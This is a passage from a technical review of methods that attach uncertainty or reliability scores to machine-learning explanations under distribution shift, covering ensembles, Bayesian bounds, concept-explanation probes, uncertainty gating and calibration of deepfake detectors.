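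Distribution shift can improve these scores. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is piecewise linear with a finite number of pieces. It therefore becomes exactly linear far enough from the training data in any direction. An explainer that makes small changes to numerical features there will produce an excellent linear fit, a narrow interval and a high density.

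Slack and colleagues did not test their methods on shifted data. But they warn that the methods probably share a known weakness of LIME and SHAP: someone can build a model that recognizes the explainer's artificial copies and behaves differently on them. The interval around the resulting attribution could be just as narrow as any other.

### Redrawing the network

Suppose five networks are trained on the same data and are equally accurate between −1 and 1. At x = 0 the data constrain them tightly, so their slopes might be 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.06. At x = 2 their slopes might be 3, 0.5, −1, 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of about 1.36, more than twenty times as large. This spread increases under the shift, whereas the sampling interval around 3 does not reflect the shift.

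The warning depends on the networks extrapolating differently. If all five extrapolated with slopes between 2.9 and 3.1, the spread would be small even though the training data would determine the slope at x = 2 no better than before. Networks with the same architecture, training data and training procedure may well extrapolate similarly.

A large spread means that the training data did not determine the network's behaviour, but the explanation can still be correct. If the first network is the one in use, its slope at x = 2 is 3, and none of the five networks has the mean slope of 1.1.

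One way to get many networks is a deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Leaving dropout on at prediction time gives a slightly different network on each pass. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, which combines a prior with the evidence from the training data. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for all but very small networks, so people approximate it, for example with the Laplace approximation, which uses a normal distribution centered on the trained weights.

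Bykov and colleagues applied this idea in 2020 to layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network one layer at a time. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) built a more general pipeline that combined four ways of sampling networks with integrated gradients, LIME and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass. For each input feature, they reported the mean attribution, the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the slope example, the coefficient is 1.36/1.1, or about 1.2.

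The coefficient of variation conveniently combines the explanation and its uncertainty in a single map, but it is unstable when the mean is close to zero. If a feature's attribution is 0.1 in one network and −0.08 in another, the mean is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.09 and the coefficient is 9. A user could mistake this for extreme uncertainty, although both attributions indicate that the feature hardly matters.

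Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro found that guided backpropagation had low uncertainty on their datasets of small photographs, facial expressions and house prices. This may not count in its favour, because an explainer insensitive to the network will give similar maps for every member of an ensemble, whether or not the members agree. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had found that maps from guided backpropagation barely change when random numbers replace the weights of a network's upper layers.

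### How well a sample of networks represents the doubt

*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives these methods a common mathematical form. They repeatedly draw a network at random from the approximate posterior and explain that network's prediction for x. The resulting attributions follow a distribution Q, which the paper calls the explanation distribution. Drawing from the exact posterior would give an ideal distribution P. The question is how far a summary of a few samples from Q can be from the same summary of P.

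Let γ be a number computed from an explanation that changes no faster than the explanation itself, such as the attribution of one feature. Let γ̄ be its average over S sampled networks and γ* its average under P. With probability at least 1 − δ:

|γ̄ − γ*| ≤ W₁(P, Q) + D·√(log(2/δ)/(2S))

D is the largest possible distance between two explanations. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn Q into P.

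The last term is the sampling error, and it is large for ensembles of the sizes people train. At 95% confidence it is 0.61·D for five networks and 0.30·D for twenty, and reducing it to 0.05·D takes 738 networks. The bound is a worst case and real errors are usually smaller, but it guarantees little for an ensemble of five.

The first term is harder to control. One might expect a good approximation of the posterior to give a good approximation of the explanations, but a tiny change in a network's weights can flip its gradient, much as the gradient of min(x₁, x₂) flips between neighbouring inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore match networks from the exact posterior with networks from the approximate one, and separate the pairs whose explanations differ by at most L times the difference in their weights. The other pairs count at the maximum distance:

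W₁(P, Q) ≤ L·(average weight difference, counting only the well-behaved pairs) + D·(share of the other pairs)

So the approximation of the weights must be close, and the share of pairs whose members lie on opposite sides of a sudden change must also be small. The paper gives no way to measure W₁ directly without a reference set of explanations.

The bound also covers only averages. Chen and colleagues say that the variance, the coefficient of variation and quantiles, which people use as confidence scores, need a separate analysis. Even P may be too narrow under shift, since it only covers networks that the prior and the architecture make plausible. If those networks all extrapolate alike, a perfect estimate of P will still have a small spread at x = 2.

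A second result connects the spread across networks with sampling noise. When the explainer is itself random, the total variance of an attribution splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between networks of their average explanation + average variance within each network from the explainer's randomness

In the slope example, the variance between networks is 1.84 and the sampling variance is 0.006², or about 0.00004. Drawing a million more copies for each network would leave the total at 1.84. To estimate the two parts separately, someone has to run the explainer several times on each network. Running LIME once per network, as Chen and colleagues did, gives only the total.

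### What happened on distorted data

Chen and colleagues tested their framework on simulated disturbances in electrical voltage, such as sags and spikes. Because they generated the signals, they knew where each disturbance was. They scored each explanation by dividing the overlap between the region it marked and the true region by the size of their union, so a perfect match scores 1. In eight of the fifteen disturbance types, the disturbance fills nearly the whole signal and every method scores about 0.997, so the methods can be meaningfully compared only on the other seven.

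On those seven, the average explanation of a five-network ensemble scored 0.299, compared with 0.257 for a single network. The ensemble scored higher in all five test splits, but not for every type of disturbance. Averaging over Monte Carlo dropout (0.252) or the Laplace approximation (0.257) did not help. These experiments computed explanations by occlusion, which hides one stretch of the signal at a time and records the change in the predicted probability.

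The researchers then distorted the signals. Adding noise with a hundredth of the signal's power reduced the correlation between the original and the new average explanation to 0.112 on the seven harder types, and lowered the location score by 0.104, about a third of its value. Shifting the signal by four samples had much less effect. Noise therefore made the explanations worse, but the spread can warn a user of this only if the five networks also disagree more on noisy signals, which the researchers did not measure. They also applied the ensemble to real recordings of voltage sags from a power network in Cádiz, a natural shift, but they show only two examples and give no scores.

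Another of their tests is easy to misread as evidence of reliability. They took the lowest and highest attributions from four of the five networks and checked whether the fifth fell between them. It did 60.1% of the time, against an expected 60%. If the five networks are interchangeable, the one left out is equally likely to have any rank, so it should be the lowest or highest, and fall outside the range, two times in five. The slopes at x = 2 give exactly 60%, since leaving out −1 or 3 gives a miss and leaving out 0.5, 1 or 2 gives a hit, and they would still pass if they were all wrong in the same way.

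The 60% is therefore the coverage for one more network trained by the same procedure. It also holds on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't indicate whether the spread is wide enough. Conformal explanation intervals, covered in a later section, use a similar symmetry argument with a reference value chosen in advance.

An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training and explaining. This is one reason to defer explanations based only on the prediction's uncertainty, which takes less compute.

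### Spread in a score and doubt about importance

Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues argue in *REPEAT* (AAAI 2025) that the spread of a pixel's attribution scores does not show how certain we can be that the pixel is important. Suppose a pixel counts as important if its score is above 2, and one pixel scores 5.6 ± 0.1 and another 5.6 ± 1.2. Both are certainly important, because both intervals lie entirely above 2, but a map of standard deviations would still mark the second as doubtful.

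The method runs a randomized explainer ten times on one network and each time marks the pixels that score above the image's average. A pixel marked in a share p of the runs has uncertainty p(1 − p), which is 0 when all the runs agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly.

At x = 2, this rule gives an uncertainty of zero if a feature counts as important when its slope is steeper than 0.2 in either direction, because x is then important in all five networks. The networks still differ in how strongly the output depends on x, and in one of them the output falls as x rises. Whether these differences matter depends on what the user wants to know, but a score of importance alone would miss the reversed sign.

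The full method also departs from the simple rule in order to rank the important pixels. It multiplies each mark by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the image, and uses the average of these products as p. A pixel that is above the threshold in every run but scores half as much as the strongest pixel would then get p = 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty. The effect is small when scores are close together, as in the paper's example image, where they range from about 0.79 to 0.81. With an explainer whose scores vary widely, this weighting would bring back some of the problem the method was meant to solve.

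The most useful result for distribution shift comes from a test in which Wickstrøm and colleagues mixed everyday photographs with satellite images. They checked whether the total uncertainty of an explanation was higher for the satellite images, using a score where 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect separation in the wrong direction. The two networks, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, had learned from everyday photographs. With the PASCAL-VOC photographs as the familiar set, the results were:

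| Source of the uncertainty | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| REPEAT | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| RELAX (spread of scores across random masks) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients, spread over ten randomly masked copies | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Plain gradients, spread over ten randomly masked copies | 0.797 | 0.002 |

RELAX, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, consistently gave the unfamiliar images lower uncertainty scores. With integrated gradients, the unfamiliar images almost always scored higher on one network and lower on the other. A user who did not know which images were unfamiliar could not tell whether a high or a low score marked them. These results are direct evidence that the spread from repeating an explanation of one network can shrink under shift.

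REPEAT's success is harder to interpret, because it also repeats the explanation of a single network and so has no obvious access to what the training data covered. The satellite images may lack a distinct foreground object, which would put more pixels close to the threshold. If so, the method may respond to the type of image instead of its unfamiliarity, and an unfamiliar photograph with one clear object could still get a low uncertainty. The shift from everyday photographs to satellite images is also much larger than a change of hospital. Finally, the method explains a network's internal representation of an image, not a class prediction, so it's unclear how well the result carries over to explanations of predictions.

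### Agreement between different kinds of model

The networks in an ensemble usually share an architecture, but *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares models from different families. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, and compared their SHAP attributions wherever all five models made the same prediction. The comparison used the rank correlation ρ, which is 1 when two models put the features in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

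In one example from COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending, the tree model XGBoost and a logistic regression both rated certain defendants as high-risk. For these defendants, the attributions identified prior convictions as the main factor for XGBoost and age for the logistic regression, and each was correct for its own model.

The Explanation Reliability Score R(x) is the average rank correlation over all pairs of the k models:

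R(x) = 2/(k(k − 1)) · Σ ρ(φᵢ, φⱼ), summed over pairs i < j

R depends on the chosen set of models as well as the input. Suppose two models rank four features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 3. The correlation between these rankings, and so R, is 0.8. Adding a third model that ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1 lowers R to −0.33, although the first two explanations have not changed.

To validate R, the study computed it from four of the models and checked the explanation against the fifth. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases when R was above 0.7 and in 34.1%, barely above chance, when R was below 0.5. So R ranks explanations well on this data. However, the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 came from the same datasets as the validation. Thackshanaramana also describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees, and its use on other data as an extrapolation.

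The study split each dataset at random into training and test parts, so it did not test R under distribution shift. R is defined only for inputs on which the models agree about the prediction, and these made up only 68.3% of the test cases even on familiar data. Models tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so R would often be unavailable where a user needs it most. Where the models do agree on unfamiliar inputs, R could still be high if they extrapolate in the same way.

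The thresholds also come from tree and linear models. In a separate comparison, two neural networks that made the same prediction had an average correlation of 0.552, compared with 0.717 for two tree models. R may be low for neural networks even on familiar inputs.

An ensemble can have no spread at all. In one control experiment, the study trained XGBoost twice with different random seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1.000 on every dataset. This was presented as proof that training noise plays no role. But the two models were probably identical, because XGBoost by default uses every row and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed has no effect. Anyone who uses agreement as a confidence score should first check that the models differ.

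### Concept explanations and the probe dataset

Explaining a whole class through concepts requires running the network on a probe dataset, usually images labelled with the concepts they contain, which gives researchers another thing to vary. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, kept a scene-recognition network fixed and changed only the probe dataset, using ADE20k and Pascal, two large collections of labelled photographs.

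The explanations differed drastically between the two datasets. With ADE20k, the top concepts for a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". For a corn field, the Pascal explanation included "dog", a concept that appears in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. When the researchers used each dataset to label 123 individual neurons, 60 received very different labels. They also used each dataset to estimate the direction inside the network that represents a concept. The average similarity between the two estimates was 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, although each direction identified its concept fairly well within its own dataset.

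Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. That keeps the explanation relevant to what the network learned, but it does not help a user decide which concepts in an explanation are reliable. An interval from resampling images within one probe dataset wouldn't help much either, because a concept missing from the dataset, such as "ice rink", will be missing from every sample.

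U-ACE (Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations), the method of Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, makes the interval depend on how much evidence the probe dataset contains. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in a common space, so that a concept needs only a name and no labelled images. It has two stages:

1. For each image and concept, compute an activation and an error. Let θ be the angle between the image and the concept's name in CLIP's space. Let α be the angle that measures how badly the network's own internal features reproduce CLIP's scores for that concept over the probe dataset. The activation is cos θ · cos α, and the error is sin θ · sin α. If the network does not encode the concept, α is large, so the activation shrinks and the error grows.
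2. Fit a Bayesian linear regression that predicts the network's class scores from the activations. The prior pulls a concept's weight towards zero more strongly when its average error ε is large.

With a single concept, the variance of its weight w is:

variance of w = 1 / (β·Σ m² + ε²/λ)

Here m is the activation on each image, and β and λ are constants fitted to the data. Suppose β = 1 and ε²/λ = 0.05. If 100 images each have an activation of 0.5, the sum of m² is 25 and the standard deviation of w is 0.2. If only one image has that activation and the rest have zero, the sum is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 1.8. The interval is wider in the second case because there is little evidence about the concept, which would not be apparent from sampling noise alone.

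Piratla and colleagues demonstrated this on a network that separates red and green images from blue and white ones. Red and green were equally important by design. When they left red out of the probe dataset, most methods gave red the wrong importance, which could lead a user to think the network relied mainly on green. U-ACE gave red a large uncertainty, and the difference in importance between the two colours was not statistically significant.

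They also repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal for a scene classifier. They scored each concept by its position in the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how much the scores changed between the two datasets. U-ACE's scores changed by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the other automatic methods. The scores from an oracle that used human labels for the concepts changed by 0.41, so poor concept recognition does not fully explain the instability.

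Some of U-ACE's advantage comes from how it is built. It pushes uncertain concepts towards zero on both datasets, and scores near zero differ little from each other. An estimator that ranked the concepts in a fixed order regardless of the data would show no change. U-ACE was also closer to the oracle's ranking than its competitors were, with an average gap of 0.09 on ADE20k and 0.11 on Pascal, which suggests that it retains real information. But the oracle is a weak standard because it depends heavily on the probe dataset.

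Piratla and colleagues also tried estimating the uncertainty by rerunning the first stage with different random seeds and data splits. They found that the resulting spread was a poor measure of uncertainty and that their formula worked better.

U-ACE's formula takes CLIP's scores as given and does not model CLIP's uncertainty about a concept. In a specialized field such as medical imaging, the data may be unfamiliar to CLIP itself, and the error term would then compare the network with a faulty reference.

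## Scores that judge the input instead of the explanation

The scores in the previous section need at least one finished explanation, and often many. Other scores use only the input, the network's prediction and the training data, so a program can compute them before deciding whether to run the explainer. Some measure how uncertain the network is about its prediction, and others measure how far the input is from the training data. Because these scores don't depend on the explanation, they can help detect a bad one only if explanations tend to fail where the network is uncertain or the input is unusual.

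### Uncertainty as a gate

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tests whether epistemic uncertainty can decide how much computation to spend on an explanation. The procedure is simple:

1. Get predictions for the input from several versions of the model, such as the members of an ensemble or repeated passes with Monte Carlo dropout.
2. Compute the variance of the probability that these versions give to the predicted class. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 have a variance of 0.0003, and probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.08.
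3. If the variance is below a threshold, run a cheap explainer.
4. If it is above the threshold, run a costlier explainer, or defer the explanation.

If the uncertainty estimate takes m queries to the model per input, an explanation takes d, and the gate defers a share ν of the inputs, then gating takes q = m/d + (1 − ν) times as many queries as explaining every input. With 50 dropout passes and a LIME run of 5,000 copies, m/d is 0.01, so deferring half of the inputs reduces the number of queries to 51%.

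The researchers tested the gate mainly on tables of measurements of wines, dry beans and rice grains. Their main model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. They explained its predictions with SHAP. To imitate unpredictable conditions, they added random noise to 500 test inputs at ten levels, up to a fifth of each feature's standard deviation, which gave 5,000 cases. An explanation counted as stable if it ranked at least about 85% of feature pairs in the same order as the explanation of the clean input.

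The table shows how many of the remaining explanations were stable after the gate deferred the most uncertain cases. The first column follows from the study's reported precision and recall.

| Dataset | Stable, none deferred | Stable, 10% deferred | Stable, 50% deferred | Share of all stable explanations kept at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64.5% | 64.8% | 73.5% | 57.0% |
| Bean | 81.1% | 89.0% | 99.6% | 61.4% |
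| Rice | 87.7% | 93.7% | 100% | 57.0% |

The gate removed nearly every unstable explanation for the beans and rice data, but most of those explanations were already stable. About three quarters of the rice explanations it deferred at the 50% setting were stable. On the wine data, it raised the share of stable explanations by only nine percentage points.

The study attributes the weak result on wine to the forest's uncertainty varying too little across test inputs. The coefficient of variation was 0.50 for wine, 1.57 for beans and 1.44 for rice. If every input is about equally uncertain, no threshold can separate them. Anyone can compute this coefficient before adopting a gate, without labels or explanations, but a high value does not guarantee success. The study also tested a small neural network, using Monte Carlo dropout for the uncertainty and LIME for the explanations. Its uncertainty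 varied more on wine than the forest's did (a coefficient of 0.71), yet gating made the average explanation slightly less stable. The table gives the average stability, where 1 means the same ranking as on the clean input.

| Dataset | Forest with SHAP, none deferred | Forest with SHAP, 50% deferred | Neural network with LIME, none deferred | Neural network with LIME, 50% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
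| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Bean | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

Deferring 70% of the wine explanations lowered the network's figure further, to 0.722. The gate therefore improves stability most for the forest, but it saves the least computation there because a fast algorithm already computes SHAP values for trees. For neural networks explained with LIME, the gate saves a lot of computation, but the gains in stability are smaller and do not appear on every dataset.

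### Does uncertainty identify the unstable explanations?

The study's main result is a strong negative correlation between uncertainty and stability across noise levels, not across inputs. For each model and explainer, the researchers averaged uncertainty and stability over up to 100 inputs at each of three to seven noise levels, then correlated the averages. Stronger noise raises uncertainty and makes explanations less stable, so the two averages move in opposite directions even if uncertainty is useless for judging a single input.

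| Noise | Uncertainty of A | Stability of A | Uncertainty of B | Stability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

As the average uncertainty rises from 0.055 to 0.165, the average stability falls from 0.75 to 0.60, a perfect correlation of −1. But at every noise level, a gate would defer input A, which has the more stable explanation. The study reports a correlation of exactly −1 over seven noise levels for a network that classifies photographs of tomato leaves. One of the adversarial attacks had only three strengths, and with three points a correlation of −1 occurs by chance one time in six.

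Another experiment in the study avoids this problem. The researchers sorted clean test inputs into three equal groups by uncertainty, drew 50 from each, and added the same amounts of noise to all of them. Explanations were most stable in the low-uncertainty group and clearly least stable in the high-uncertainty group, on all three datasets and at all three noise levels. This is good evidence that uncertainty helps rank individual explanations, but the researchers ran this experiment only with the random forest and SHAP.

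It is less clear that the forest's variance measures a lack of training data. If each tree is deep enough to predict with near certainty, and a share p of the trees votes for the class, the variance is about p(1 − p), which is roughly 0.05 when 95% of the trees agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. Trees also split their votes where data are plentiful but the labels contradict each other, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

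Far from the training data, the forest's variance may not rise. A decision tree compares each feature with fixed thresholds, so every value above the highest threshold leads to the same leaf. A wine with ten times the alcohol of any wine in the training data gets the same prediction and variance as an otherwise identical wine just above the highest threshold. This also affects the study's two gradient-boosted tree models, whose uncertainty estimates came from a separate random forest. The noise in the deferral test was too small to reveal the problem. Shuffling some features between inputs, the disturbance that came closest to creating unfamiliar combinations of features, gave the weakest correlations.

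The researchers also tested faithfulness by replacing up to five of SHAP's top-ranked features with typical values and measuring the squared change in the model's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The change was larger for low-uncertainty inputs, which they took as a sign of more faithful explanations. But the test may just give higher scores to confident predictions. For example, if a model gives one input a probability of 0.99 and another 0.60, and both drop to 0.5 when their top features are replaced, the two explanations are equally good, since each identifies the features that account for the whole margin. Yet the squared changes are 21.1 and 0.16, so the confident input scores about 130 times higher. Dividing each change by the effect of replacing random features of the same input would make the comparison fairer.

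In a further test, the researchers added columns of random numbers to the data and retrained the models. Explanations of uncertain inputs gave more weight to the random columns. But an overfitted model can use such a column, and a faithful explanation would then have to include it. The result shows that the models relied more on noise for uncertain inputs, which is not a fault in the explanations.

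Finally, the study measured the benefits of deferral but not of switching to an explainer that uses more computation. More computation reduces sampling noise, but it can't help where the training data left the network's behaviour undetermined, as with the slope at x = 2 in the previous section. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to identify those cases.

### Rejecting explanations where data are scarce

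Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, give a different reason for withholding explanations. They argue that an explanation describes the model, and that the model is informative about the world only where it had enough data. Where epistemic uncertainty is high, they would reject the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training for this input. This can mean rejecting an explanation that describes the model perfectly.

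For the remaining inputs, they use aleatoric uncertainty to choose the type of explanation. The user gets a feature attribution if it is low and a counterfactual explanation, which shows how the input would have to differ for the prediction to change, if it is high. Their counterfactual is the closest training example with a different label, which tends to be close to the input when the classes overlap there.

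This requires separating the two kinds of uncertainty. One of their three methods uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a prediction is: 1 bit for an even split between two classes and 0 for certainty. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. If two models both predict 0.5 for each class, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one model is certain of the first class and the other is certain of the second, the average prediction and the total are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Of the other two methods, one uses distances to the class centres, and the other uses the labels and distances of the nearest training examples.

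The evidence for the rejection rule is weak. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations each threshold would reject, which does not show whether the rejected ones were worse. They also show the most uncertain test case from each of two datasets. The first is a glass sample whose SHAP explanation highlights barium and refractive index, and the sample is an outlier on both features. That explanation may well be accurate, since the extreme values could have driven the prediction. The second is a handwritten digit whose counterfactual makes no sense to a person.

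They also report that, with the nearest-neighbour method, rejecting the 30% most uncertain cases strengthened the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and the instability of SHAP explanations on eight of ten datasets and left it unchanged on two. With the ensemble method, the correlation became stronger on four datasets and weaker on five. This tests how well aleatoric uncertainty tracks instability in the remaining cases, so it supports the rejection rule only indirectly.

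Uncertainty estimates can also degrade under shift. In *Explainability of Predictive Uncertainty Models Under Drift in the Telecom Domain*, a workshop presentation, Walchatwar, Hata and Kattepur (2026) injected drift into four measures of radio signal strength and quality in mobile-network data. They compared the errors that two kinds of model predicted for themselves with the actual errors. The figures are normalized gaps between predicted and actual errors, so lower is better. The corrected rows show results after a calibration step applied after training.

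| Model | No drift | 10% drift | 25% drift | 50% drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout network | 0.847 | 0.912 | 1.034 | 1.256 |
| Dropout network, corrected | 0.142 | 0.158 | 0.171 | 0.203 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| Ensemble of five, corrected | 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.067 |

The dropout network's gap grew by nearly half, with or without the correction, while the ensemble's hardly changed. A gate that relies on dropout could therefore become less reliable as the data drift, and a threshold chosen beforehand would no longer mean the same thing. The study does not show whether the explanations also got worse, because its results include no measure of their quality. Its SHAP and LIME explanations also describe the predicted uncertainty, not the prediction.

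### Deepfake detectors on unseen generators

Added noise and injected drift are artificial. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) provides a better test of explanations under realistic shift, using networks that estimate the probability that a picture of a face is fake. New programs for generating fakes appear constantly, so a detector in use is regularly given kinds of forgery that were absent from its training data. Biswas tested three published detectors, all trained on face swaps, on fakes from up to 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. Some generators swap faces, some animate a face with another person's movements, and some synthesize the whole face.

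Biswas measured detection skill as the probability that the detector scores a random fake above a random real picture, so 0.5 is chance. For Xception, a convolutional network, skill ranged from 0.95 for a face-swapping program down to 0.43. To measure the faithfulness of Xception's Grad-CAM heatmaps, Biswas divided each image into 64 patches, removed one patch at a time and recorded the change in the predicted probability that the image was fake. Faithfulness is the rank correlation between these changes and each patch's importance in the heatmap.

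The correlation between average faithfulness and the detector's skill was 0.94 across 20 generators. The heatmap highlighted the patches whose removal changed the output when the detector recognized a generator well, but it was unrelated to the effect of removing patches when the detector could not recognize the generator.

Biswas first tried deletion curves, which put the generators in the opposite order from rank correlations. An accurate detector gives fakes a probability close to 1, and removing a patch hardly lowers it, so absolute changes are small even when the heatmap is right. Rank correlations don't depend on the size of the changes. Gupta and colleagues' insertion and deletion scores are probably distorted in a similar way.

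The correlation of 0.94 is between averages for whole generators, so it does not show which individual heatmaps are wrong. Its cause is also uncertain. Grad-CAM highlights evidence for a class, and a picture that the detector classifies as real may contain little evidence for "fake", so low faithfulness may partly reflect the choice of output to explain. In practice, the detector's skill is unknown, because measuring it requires knowing which pictures are fake.

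Biswas therefore used a substitute that needs no labels, the average entropy of the detector's predictions over a batch of images from one source. Higher entropy went with lower skill on all three detectors, with correlations of −0.95 for a vision transformer, and −0.84 for Xception and −0.38 for EfficientNet-B4, both convolutional networks. The direction is consistent enough to be useful for comparing sources, though the correlation is weak on EfficientNet-B4.

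Uncertainty about a single picture is less dependable when the detector is poor, because a poor detector is often confidently wrong. When Biswas kept only the 40% of pictures on which Xception was most confident, 20.6% of its predictions were wrong. Selecting whole batches by the spread of their scores instead lowered the error to 15.3%. For the vision transformer, a better detector overall, confidence in the single picture worked better. These are prediction errors, but a gate that defers explanations has the same problem.

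#### Calibration fitted on old data

The study is also relevant to calibrating explanation scores. Biswas fitted a calibrator, which maps the detector's raw output to a corrected probability, on six face-swapping generators that the detector handled fairly well, then applied it unchanged to all 21 generators. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual share of fakes, for four of them.

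| Generator | Detection skill | No calibrator | Frozen calibrator | Calibrator fitted on this generator's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | 0.943 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| DDIM | 0.766 | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| DiT | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.015 |
| PixArt | 0.433 | 0.580 | 0.514 | 0.024 |

The frozen calibrator's error averaged 0.033 where the detector's skill was above 0.85 and 0.451 where it was below 0.60. Three kinds of calibrator failed in the same way, with correlations between skill and error of about −0.98. About 100 labelled pictures from the new generator were enough to calibrate a detector at any level of skill. For a detector with no skill, though, the calibrator gives nearly every picture the same probability, equal to the share of fakes, which is the calibrated but useless case from the first section.

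An explanation score calibrated on old data could fail in the same way on new data, but it may be easier to refit because a faithfulness test like Biswas's needs no human labels. The test takes 64 extra queries per picture, and someone could run it on a sample from the new source to see whether high scores still go with faithful heatmaps. Like other deletion tests, though, it shows the network partly hidden pictures.

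#### An error in the measurement of calibration

A preliminary version of the study had instead concluded that unskilled detectors stay badly calibrated even with labels from the new generator. Biswas traced this to a flaw in how calibration error was calculated. The usual procedure sorts predictions by their stated probability, cuts the list into bins of equal size, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of fakes. If many predictions are tied, the sort leaves them in their original order. Datasets often list all the fakes together, so the bins then contain only fakes or only real pictures.

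Suppose eight of ten pictures are fake and a calibrator gives every picture a 0.8 probability of being fake. The calibration is perfect, so the error should be 0. But if the file lists the fakes first and the calculation splits it in order into five bins of two, four bins contain only fakes and have an error of 0.2 each, and the fifth contains only real pictures and has an error of 0.8. The average is 0.32. In general, the false error is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of fakes. In Biswas's data, the share of fakes differed slightly between fitting and testing, so the true error of such a constant prediction was 0.008, but the flawed calculation gave 0.268.

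The flaw is most harmful for weak detectors, because a common kind of calibrator gives them nearly constant outputs. On Xception, it produced a correlation of −0.86 between skill and error, even with labels from the new generator. Breaking ties at random corrected the flaw and changed the correlation to 0.01. Apparent differences in calibration between demographic groups also disappeared. The flaw did not affect the results for raw probabilities, which had no ties, or the faithfulness result, which does not involve calibration error.

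Explanation scores are likely to have ties too. For example, the share of ten runs in which a pixel counts as important can take only eleven values. Anyone checking the calibration of such a score should first randomize the order of tied cases or group cases by their exact score.

### Distance to the training data

Uncertainty can be low on an unfamiliar input. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it pictures of clothing. It was often about 99% sure that a shirt was an eight. They recommend trust scores, which compare the input directly with the training data:

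trust score = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class)

A score of 1 means the input is equally far from both. Clothing pictures had significantly lower scores than digits. Images flagged by a separate outlier test averaged 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the rest.

The trust score is a ratio of distances, so it doesn't directly measure how unusual an input is. Let a be the distance from the input to the closest training example of the predicted class, and D the distance from that example to the closest one of any other class. The input is then at most a + D from another class, so its trust score is at most 1 + D/a. If D is 10, an input with a = 100 can score no more than 1.1, but one with a = 5 can score as high as 3. An ordinary input that is 4 from the predicted class and 6 from the nearest other class scores 1.5. Very distant inputs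 therefore score close to 1 or lower, but moderately unusual ones can score higher than familiar ones near a class boundary.

Delaney and colleagues applied the score to counterfactual explanations of digits that the network had misread. They compared three methods:

- One retrieves the nearest training image from the other class. The result is a real image, so it resembles the training data by construction.
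- Another uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images, together with typical examples of each class. It often gave blurry digits, with an average trust score of 0.977.
- The last searches for a small change in the pixels that alters the prediction. It often gave images that looked the same as the original, with almost the same trust scores.

A counterfactual from the last method can be accurate, because the tiny change does alter the network's answer. Its low trust score reflects the network's sensitivity to changes a person can't see. The first method's counterfactual looks sensible but may be much further from the original than necessary. A user who wants advice on what to change should prefer the realistic example, while an engineer looking for weaknesses in the network may learn more from the unrealistic one.

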